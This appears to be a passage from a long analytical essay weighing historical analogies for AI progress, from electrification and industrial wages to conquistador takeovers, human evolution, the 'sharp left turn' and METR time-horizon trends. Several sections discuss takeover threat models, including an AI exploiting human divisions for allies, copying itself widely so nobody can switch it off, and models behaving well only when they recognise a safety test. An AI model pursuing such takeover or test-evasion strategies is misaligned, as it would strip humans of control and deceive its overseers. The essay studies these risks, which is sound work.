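In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals one, while any value above zero would eventually lead to explosive growth. But Garfinkel also ran a version of the test on population data up to 1700, and the plausible values of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady growth and strong acceleration. Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in bursts, since the economy of 1820 was surprisingly large under his model. He added that bursts don't rule out an explosion, because Hanson's model consists of bursts and predicts an even faster one.

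Garfinkel's objection is strong enough that ancient growth rates shouldn't be used to predict a date. It weakens Davidson's argument less, because that argument is about what happens when a company can buy workers and doesn't depend on the population in the year 0. Some of the evidence for or against it will come from the present economy.

### What the adoption figures measure

In the US Census Bureau's regular surveys, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). If the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half in early 2031. That would be much faster than electric motors spread, but the comparison is unfair because the Census figure counts a firm whose manager drafts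 emails with a chatbot, whereas David's 5 percent was a share of all the power used in factories.

A closer equivalent for AI is the share of working time that involves it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. By that measure, AI stood roughly where electric motors had stood in 1899. AI reached that level less than three years after ChatGPT, whereas motors reached it about seventeen years after the first power stations. If AI takes as long as motors did to go from that level to half, it will reach half around 2045, or around 2029 if it stays about six times faster. The figure predates the spread of agents in 2026, so the share has probably risen since.

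ChatGPT's audience grew faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. In September 2025 they argued that its growth had slowed once curious early users ran out, and cited its rise from 100 million to 200 million users. But OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, a fourfold increase in fourteen months. This only slightly supports the view that AI is diffusing quickly, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user.

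Profit data favour the view that AI's economic effects will arrive slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were rolling out agents widely, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37 percent. We would expect this from David's history if firms have adopted AI but not yet reorganised around it, like factories that had bought electric motors but not yet been rebuilt to use them. We would also expect it if competition led firms to pass the savings on to customers, in which case profits would be a poor measure of how much AI had changed.

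Software should show the effects of AI earlier than other industries, because programmers adopted it first. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a programmer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If a third of the work becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, total output rises by 27 percent, close to the 30 percent in the study. The match may be luck, since coding activity can rise without coding getting faster by the same amount.

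Customer spending is the best evidence for the fast reading. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters cited a source for an even steeper rise at Anthropic (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). People rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them, although some of this revenue comes from firms that are still experimenting.

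Together these two companies take in roughly a tenth of 1 percent of world output, far too little to move growth statistics. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano described how a fast-growing sector could stay hidden in this way. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the total, and ten points a year or two later. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would approach a tenth of world output in about four years. Growth rates like that rarely last, and revenue measures firms' sales rather than the value they add. Even so, an economist who waits for AI to appear in the national accounts could get very little warning.

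The slow reading therefore describes the economy of 2026 better, because adoption is wide but shallow and most firms have not reorganised. This doesn't show that the next ten years will look the same, since proponents of the fast reading, such as Christiano, also expect the early years to look like this. The growth of revenue and working hours over the next few years could distinguish the two views better than the present figures can.

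### Wages, cities and systemic risk

Britain's industrialization shows how much harm a beneficial technology can do before most people benefit from it. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital, and the rate of profit doubled. Someone who started work in 1785 could have worked for half a century and seen very little of that gain. Some workers became poorer even as average wages rose, such as the handloom weavers, whose pay fell by more than half as power looms spread.

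Machines did not cause all of this. Britain was at war with France for much of the period and its population was growing quickly, and both held wages down. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, has published a wage series in which wages rise sooner. But few historians dispute that the new cities were unhealthy. In the early 1840s, life expectancy at birth was around 25 in Manchester, against about 41 in England and Wales as a whole.

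Wages did catch up after the middle of the century, which is often cited as reassurance, but they did so while employers still needed workers to run the machines. If AI could do nearly all work, as Davidson's argument requires, employers would no longer have that need, and the British precedent would give no reason to expect wages to recover. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people would still be employed to direct the machines, so the precedent would apply much better.

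Faster economic growth makes the same harms harder to repair. Parliament passed its first effective factory law in 1833, about half a century after the first large mills, by which time the British economy had grown perhaps threefold. If output doubled every three months, as in Hanson's next growth mode, the economy would grow 256-fold in the two years it took to draft a law. Resilience depends on having time to notice harm and respond, and growth as fast as Hanson and Davidson forecast would leave very little, though neither derives a probability of catastrophe from this.

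Writing in *Foreign Policy*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) rejects comparisons of AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification as reflexive, and argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons instead. He sees in both the same systemic risks, the same need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

Industrial history contains plenty of systemic risk, including some of what Chakravorti fears. In the 1840s British investors poured money into railways, many of which were never built, and lost much of it when share prices collapsed. Coal-fired industry began to change the climate more than a century before governments tried to limit it, and factories made the mass slaughter of the First World War possible. People who use the industrial comparison to reassure others usually leave these harms out, so Chakravorti is right about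 how they use it.

Electrification had no early accident or attack that could have killed millions of people at once. When a dynamo failed, the lights went out in one district, and engineers could fix the design before building the next. If AI failures stay local, societies can learn from them as they did from electrical fires. But a failure shared by millions of copies of one model, or a plague made with a model's help, might cause widespread harm before societies could learn from it. Neither the slow nor the fast reading of economic history shows how likely that is.

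## Conquest and the rise of the human species

People who fear the worst from AI often compare it to a rival rather than an invention. Some cite the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew an empire. Others cite early humans, whose brains differed only modestly from those of other apes but whose descendants took over the planet. In both cases a more capable party displaced a less capable one, and the losers couldn't reverse it. Neither case shows when AI might displace humans, but people use both to argue that it could happen quickly.

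### Three small armies

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made the argument from conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). He was arguing against a simple model of takeover, which he described later that year in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. An AI would probably start out in a laboratory with little money and no army, so on this model it would need godlike powers to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo offered three early sixteenth-century conquerors as counterexamples.

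| Conqueror | Own force | Target | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men and 13 horses | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | April 1519 to August 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca Empire, which was larger | Captured the emperor in 1532, but resistance lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Ports around the Indian Ocean | 1506 to 1513, by Kokotajlo's count |

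Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for invading without permission, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out, killing many, but they came back the next year with a huge army of local allies and captured it. Pizarro, who probably learned from Cortés, ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso's enemies had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannon than he did, but the Portuguese had better ships.

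Kokotajlo thought technology explained only part of this. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guessed that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. They had already invaded the Canary Islands and built forts along the African coast, while the Aztecs had never dealt with people from another continent. He concluded that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes let a tiny force win quickly, so a takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think.

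In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. The numbers from Mexico fit this well. When Cortés landed, the Aztec Empire had about ten thousand people for each of his men. By the final assault, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two sides were fairly evenly matched.

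### Allies, smallpox and failed expeditions

About 99 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán was indigenous, which makes it less clear whose conquest it was. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations, and their leaders used the Spaniards against them. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a handful of exceptional men defeated an empire. He also rejects the idea that the conquest was complete within a few years, because the Spaniards long governed through local rulers who kept much of their power.

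Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs recast an exploitative conquest as a just war. A conquistador hoping for a reward from the king also had good reason to credit his own cleverness rather than the Tlaxcalans. Still, Kokotajlo's argument allows for a large role for allies, and the way the alliance ended lends it some support. Tlaxcala kept some privileges, but Spain broke its treaties and came to rule its former allies as well as its enemies.

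Matthew Barnett, who has also criticised AI risk analogies in general, replied to the essay that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor in 1520, between the Spaniards' expulsion from Tenochtitlán and their return. In Peru it killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons. Most Spaniards were immune because they had caught smallpox as children.

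Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over their governments. He and Barnett mainly disagreed about how much power a society loses when most of its people die. Kokotajlo treated the losses as roughly proportional, so if nine in ten people had died, the odds against the invaders would have fallen from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. Barnett thought such a society would hardly be a civilisation, because its chain of command would be in ruins. If it lost 99.9 percent of its power, the odds would have been only ten to one.

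The historical evidence supports Kokotajlo on this point. He estimates that about half the Inca population had died by the time Pizarro arrived. Four years later Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, raised an army that besieged them in Cuzco and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. An empire with a ruined chain of command could not have done nearly that much. But the civil war had also given Pizarro allies and a divided enemy, and that war might not have happened without smallpox.

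Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories. Before reading them, he recorded his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, including that steel armour and horses would prove more important than guns. This was good practice, though he judged the results himself.

The Spanish advantage was probably more than modest. When Pizarro's men seized Atahualpa, they killed thousands of his followers without losing any of their own, although many Spaniards did swap their metal armour for Aztec quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Afonso's campaigns are better evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, but he took ports rather than empires. He also failed to capture Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders as he had planned.

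Kokotajlo argued that he had not picked only successful conquests, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But Spaniards who attacked smaller societies often lost. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent until the 1880s. Empires may have been easier to conquer because they had one ruler to kidnap and a tax system to seize.

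### What an AI would have instead

An AI would easily find divisions to exploit. Governments and companies already want AI to beat their rivals, as the Tlaxcalans wanted Spanish swords. Kokotajlo imagines a struggle between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers wins, but by then the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

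The conquistadors' experience is harder for an AI to match, because no AI has practised taking over countries. Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence would make up for this lack of experience. People have also had warnings that Atahualpa lacked, including the AI break-ins of 2026.

The obvious counterpart to disease is an engineered plague, which could not infect a machine. Barnett thought this was the better lesson to draw from the Americas. But the conquistadors did not plan the epidemics, and their home was across an ocean, where the Aztecs couldn't reach it. An AI runs on computers in its opponents' territory. If it killed most people today, it would lose the workers who keep its power stations running. It would have a reason to wait until robots could do that work, or to copy itself so widely that nobody could switch it off.

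Kokotajlo does not think AIs would have to be united to take over. Cortés fought other Spaniards during his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while still conquering Peru. Kokotajlo says he can only partly explain why the Incas didn't play the Spaniards off against one another, but he presumes that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. They shared a language and a king, and every faction expected to profit from Spanish rule. Copies of one AI model might also share aims, but systems from rival companies might not. If some AIs reliably stayed on the human side, people would have an advantage the Incas lacked, since no large group of Spaniards fought to keep an Inca ruler independent.

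The conquests are a precedent for losing control and for mass death, but not for extinction. The population of central Mexico may have fallen by more than 80 percent within a century, mostly because of disease, yet millions of descendants of the Aztecs and their neighbours are alive today. The conquerors wanted people alive as workers and taxpayers. An AI that could do all the work itself would not have that reason to keep people alive, so the outcome could be worse.

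### From chimpanzees to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same basic parts. Yet there are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people do with their forests. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* explains that this is the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump in AI. If a modest change in the brain gave humans control of the planet, a small gain in AI ability might also bring a huge gain in power.

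If a threefold increase in size were all that separated a chimpanzee from a person, AI could cross the same gap in about a year. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, and effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. This rough calculation doesn't show when AI would cross the gap, because nobody can say which model corresponds to the chimpanzee.

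Human power also grew slowly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming, which began Hanson's second growth mode, is only about 12,000 years old. People had essentially modern brains for most of that time without dominating the planet, because they first had to accumulate knowledge. AI might skip much of that wait, since it can start with what people have already written down.

The severity this analogy implies depends on which species is compared to humanity. Several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, lived alongside our ancestors 60,000 years ago. All of them are now extinct, though scientists still debate how much our species was to blame. Chimpanzees are endangered, while fewer than 2 percent of all mammal species have died out since 1500. People rarely set out to exterminate the species they destroyed, and usually wanted their land or meat. A superintelligence could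 likewise harm people without being hostile to them. But people design and train AI, which gives them a chance to influence its goals that Neanderthals never had with our ancestors.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) rejected the inference from chimpanzees to a sudden jump in AI. He argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, so there should be no leap from ordinary life to superintelligence. He still expected change to be fast. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

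In a passage that Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he replies to the argument from evolution that evolution was not optimizing for technological ability. A chimpanzee's life depends mostly on other skills, and natural selection doesn't favor traits because they will be useful to distant descendants. It is unsurprising that simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at science, because there had been almost no selection for them. AI developers do select for usefulness at every stage, so they would have improved the scientific ability of their equivalent of a chimpanzee, and sold its services, long before they reached human level.

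This reply works only if developers find the simple changes as they go along. In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader pointed out that such changes to chimpanzees must have existed, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether AI developers would overlook similar ones. Developers do sometimes overlook simple changes. Letting a model reason at length before it answers is a simple idea, but companies didn't train models extensively to do so until 2024, years after the first large language models. The gain was considerable but far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's argument makes a very large jump less likely, but it doesn't rule out a series of smaller ones close together.

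### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used human evolution to argue that an AI's goals could go wrong at the same time as its abilities suddenly improve, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that some system will eventually learn to think well enough to master fields it was not specifically trained for, such as physics and bioengineering. He argues that its good behaviour will not extend to these new situations, because training instilled it only for familiar ones.

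In Soares's human example, people's desires led them to leave many descendants until culture made them far more capable and they invented contraception. He thinks abilities generalize further than goals because the world corrects false beliefs. An engineer who misunderstands steel finds out when the bridge falls, but nothing comparable happens to someone who competently pursues the wrong goal. If he is right, methods that keep weaker systems under control could all fail at once, just when failure had become disastrous.

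Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution alters genes only once a generation, while a brain learns continuously, and genes can't pass on what it has learned. Someone who learned one small thing every second for 32 years would learn about a billion things for each step evolution took, and those lessons would die with them. Language and culture let people pass on some of those lessons, so human ability grew much faster than genetic change could have allowed.

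Training a neural network involves no such waste, since each training step directly adjusts the network that developers will use. Pope therefore sees no untapped learning that an AI could suddenly start to use. He accepts that AI could advance quickly by doing AI research or producing its own training data, but he argues that these processes differ from the human leap and don't justify the same conclusions about goals.

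Pope is more convincing about training than about what happens afterwards. A model may lose most of what it learns in a day of work on a problem when the session ends, much as an early human's discoveries were lost when he died. Companies save some of this in notes and later training data. If they found a much better way to pool what millions of copies learn each day, the result might resemble the beginning of culture. But developers could anticipate such a change and test whether the model's goals survived it, which evolution could not do.

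MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, which is a stronger claim than the evolutionary argument can establish alone. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They base these estimates on recent progress in machine learning, not on human evolution.

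### A catalogue of things that went wrong

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist Miller matches thirteen ways that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe with dozens of cases from history, business and biology, including conquest and evolution. He wrote the essay with extensive help from AI.

| Risk | One of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|
| A more capable party takes over | Pizarro in Peru |
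| Seeking power as a means to other ends | Revolutionaries who first seize the army and the press |
| Hired power turns on its employer | The Praetorian Guard, which auctioned the Roman throne |
| Pursuing a measure instead of the real goal | Milk suppliers who added melamine to pass protein tests |
| Events move too fast for human control | Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes |
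| Rewriting people's values | A fungus that makes infected ants climb to where it can spread |
| Competition punishes caution | Doping in sport |
| Production that depends on suffering | Rubber extraction in the Congo Free State |
| Costs fall on bystanders | The rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere |
| Leaders knowingly risk disaster | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor |
| Tests select for deception | Volkswagen's emissions software |
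| Too many people depend on a system to shut it down | Banks that governments dare not let fail |
| Goals drift over time | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers |

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test and polluted far more on the road. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a safety test would mislead a company in the same way. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas Miller worries that training might produce deception nobody intended. His example of cuckoos is closer to this. Other birds throw out eggs that look unlike their own, so the cuckoos that reproduce are those whose eggs match.

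The Volkswagen case also shows a defence that worked, because outside researchers caught the company by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution in the United States would cause about 60 early deaths. The crime was serious, but it is a precedent only for how an AI might fail, not for a catastrophe.

The rise of oxygen comes closer in scale. More than two billion years ago, microbes called cyanobacteria began producing oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis. Oxygen poisoned many of the microbes then alive, and Miller calls the result an extinction-level precedent for an AI that makes the world unlivable while pursuing something else. The mechanism is real, since the cyanobacteria did this without hostility. The evidence for a mass extinction is much weaker, because microbes leave few fossils and nobody knows how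 many kinds disappeared. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the human gut. The change also took many millions of years, so it doesn't show how fast AI could do harm.

Some entries in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* may describe events that never happened. Miller writes that Soviet factories with quotas set by weight made a few huge, useless nails. A reader traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, and Miller replied that he had heard it many times as an economist. The reader suggested a real case from the Soviet province of Ryazan, where the party chief promised enormous meat deliveries in 1959 and met the target by slaughtering much of the region's livestock. The general point about quotas still holds, but the nail story shows how easily an illustration can be mistaken for evidence.

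### Can many precedents make a probability?

If each of Miller's thirteen risks had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. At 0.5 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. The catalogue gives no reason to prefer either figure, because it contains hardly any cases in which the danger did not lead to harm. The risks are also not independent. An AI that seized power might do so by deceiving its testers and making itself indispensable, and that one catastrophe would involve three of the thirteen risks.

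Adding more disasters to the list doesn't solve this problem. Ten mercenary armies that overthrew their employers would imply a risk of 50 percent if rulers had hired twenty such armies, and 0.5 percent if they had hired two thousand. Another of Miller's readers observed that national guards don't control most governments and that most large animals live with parasites without succumbing to them. Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger. Those defences might not work against AI, however. Immune systems have had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to parasites, and people would have much less time to adapt to AI.

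The same problem came up in a 2013 discussion of *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a project that examined past attempts to foresee and influence distant events. One reader warned that many of its cases were known only because they were prescient or important, so the ratio of successes to failures among them was almost meaningless. Another thought this too strong and asked how severe the selection was. Estimating how much more often people remember disasters than escapes would make it possible to correct for the selection, but nobody has done this for Miller's cases.

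Competitive forecasters usually start from historical rates because most stories are too specific to be probable, according to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to do this for superhuman AI by collecting reference classes. He believed nobody had attempted it before, largely because superhuman AI has no real precedent.

A single case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who claims that a small force can never take over a much larger society has to account for Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire. To estimate how often such a force succeeds, a historian would have to list every expedition that set out to conquer, including failures such as Narváez's expedition to Florida, whose landing party had only four known survivors, and then decide which expeditions an AI would most resemble.

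## What evidence would favour one analogy over another

Choosing between analogies requires observations that are likely if one is right and unlikely if another is. Even a complete list of expeditions would show only how often conquests succeed, not whether AI is more like a conqueror or an electric motor. The last column of this table gives the observation that would count most strongly against each analogy.

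| Analogy | Clock | Range of harm | Shared mechanism | Observation that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | About three school years of progress per calendar year | None of its own | Learning from experience and example | Models surpass every adult in some fields and stay below a child in others |
| Adolescence | A dangerous period lasting years or centuries | Up to extinction or permanent tyranny | Power grows faster than the ability to control it | The danger is just as great long after powerful AI arrives |
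| Discovery of fission | 3 to 12 years to a bomb, depending on the starting event | None of its own | Each gain helps to cause the next | AI does most AI research and progress gets no faster |
| Fusion power | More than 70 years, and still unfinished | Slight | Steady progress towards a goal with unknown requirements | AI takes over an entire profession, including its messiest work |
| Nuclear weapons | None | From a destroyed city to billions of deaths | Racing, accidents and deliberate use | Anyone can run powerful AI for decades and no disaster follows |
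| Electrification | About 40 years from first use to most factories | Local accidents, lost jobs | Firms must reorganise before they gain much | Most large firms rebuild themselves around AI within a few years |
| Growth modes | A new mode between about 2030 and mid-century | Changes too fast for laws to follow | Output pays for more workers, who produce more output | AI can do nearly all work and the economy still grows at 3 percent |
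| Conquest | Two years in Mexico, 40 in Peru | Subjugation and mass death | A small force exploits its opponents' divisions | AI systems reliably help people to stop other AI systems |
| Human evolution | None that anyone can use | Extinction of rival species | A small change in the mind brings a huge gain in power | Models pass the best human researchers without any jump in power |

Most of the analogies with the worst harms don't provide a usable timeline for AI. Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire a little over two years after landing, but nobody can say which event in AI development would correspond to his landing. Electrification provides a much better timeline, but its harms were much milder.

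### How much an observation should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks Hanson's growth modes and electrification are equally likely to be the right guide to AI's economic effects, so her odds are even. She gives a probability of 0.6 that at least one large bank will replace most of its office staff with AI by 2030 if growth modes are the right guide, and 0.2 if electrification is. If a bank does so, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, and her odds become 3 to 1 in favour of growth modes. If none does, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, and her odds become 2 to 1 in favour of electrification. If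 she had instead given the event a probability of 0.6 under both analogies, its occurrence should not change her odds, however much news coverage it received.

Starting odds still matter. If an observation is three times as likely under the growth-modes analogy as under its rival, someone who began at 30 to 1 against growth modes would end at 10 to 1 against. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give a ratio of three, but an event that unlikely under both analogies suggests that neither is right. Two news stories about the same set of measurements count as one observation.

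The probabilities have to be set before the events happen, because almost any event can seem to fit a favourite analogy afterwards. This table gives rough predictions on five questions. "None" means the analogy implies nothing definite, so the answer can't count for or against it.

| Analogy | Is capability growth smooth or sudden? | Does research feedback sustain itself? | How long from invention to use? | Do small accidents come first? | Can people contain it? |
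|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Smooth | No, teachers remain necessary | Short | Yes | Yes, while it is young |
| Adolescence | None | None | None | Usually | Only with better institutions |
| Atomic bomb | Sudden | Yes, above a threshold | Three weeks | No | Partly, through scarce materials |
| Fusion power | Smooth | No | Decades | None | None |
| Electrification | Smooth | Weakly | Decades | Yes | No, but standards make it safer |
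| Growth modes | Sudden change of pace | Yes | Short | None | No |
| Conquest | None | None | Months | No | Not once it has allies |
| Human evolution | Sudden | Yes, through culture | Very long | No | No |

The fourth answer for the bomb holds despite the many nuclear accidents there have been, because Harry Daghlian's fatal accident at Los Alamos, the first of its kind, came two weeks after Hiroshima.

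### How often technologies jump

The question of whether growth is smooth or sudden has the best historical data. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues looked for jumps in 38 trends, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. They measured each jump by how many years earlier it came than expected on the previous trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

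They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were worth at least a hundred. Many of these came from patchy data in which it was hard to say what the old trend was. Ten events produced a jump of over a century that also clearly broke with the past:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
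- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Nuclear weapons made the most impressive leap. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up, so the size of the jump depends on what one measures.

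Large, clear jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound, because its researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

The probability this implies for AI varies 25-fold depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. An average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, which gives AI a 1 percent chance of one in a decade. Such jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points, so a field that adds twenty data points in a decade would have about a 25 percent chance. Counting per data point seems more suitable for AI, which produces new records every few months.

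The two AI trends that Grace (2020) studied in *Discontinuous progress in history* were smooth. Chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of the trend eye-catching. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which covered just two years.

Grace also found that jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. If AI made a sudden leap, this pattern would be a reason to expect further fast progress, though Grace called the finding a quick observation that needed checking.

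Some jumps were also predictable. Early aeroplanes got faster every year but could not cross the Atlantic, so they had no effect on the record for crossing it. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record reflected years of improvement in speed all at once, and the crossing became four times as fast. AI could surprise people in the same way. If a company can't leave a model unsupervised until it is reliable enough, years of gradual improvement in reliability might lead to a sudden change in how much work the company gives it.

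### The time-horizon series

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to express AI capability in human terms. They measured the length of the tasks by timing people with relevant expertise.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
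| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March reduced recent values by up to 20 percent. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so on 20 November it published results from a suite of longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) attributes the GPT-6 Astra figure to the November results, citing the news site The Information.

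In METR's January data, the doubling time was 196 days over the full series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon, and Faisal reports 3.6 months in the November update, which is about tenfold growth a year.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, also estimated tenfold growth but predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly moving computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the prediction covers another year.

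Horizons began growing at a different rate around 2024, without an obvious jump. Land speed records followed a similar pattern. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the record began rising by 164 miles an hour each year instead of 1.8, but no car was ever ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

AI Impacts' method would also miss some very alarming leaps. At one doubling every 196 days, the ten years of progress needed to count as a moderate jump is nearly 19 doublings, or growth of about 400,000 times. A model that went overnight from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a working year would improve 2,000-fold, but that is only about six years of progress at the trend rate. Even a smooth trend is not much comfort when progress is this fast, because people have to adapt in calendar time. A smooth doubling every 3.6 months takes a model from a working week to a working year in 20 months.

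### The Epoch Capabilities Index

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the top score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026 it estimated that the top score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, so there is little sign that the pace at the frontier has changed again.

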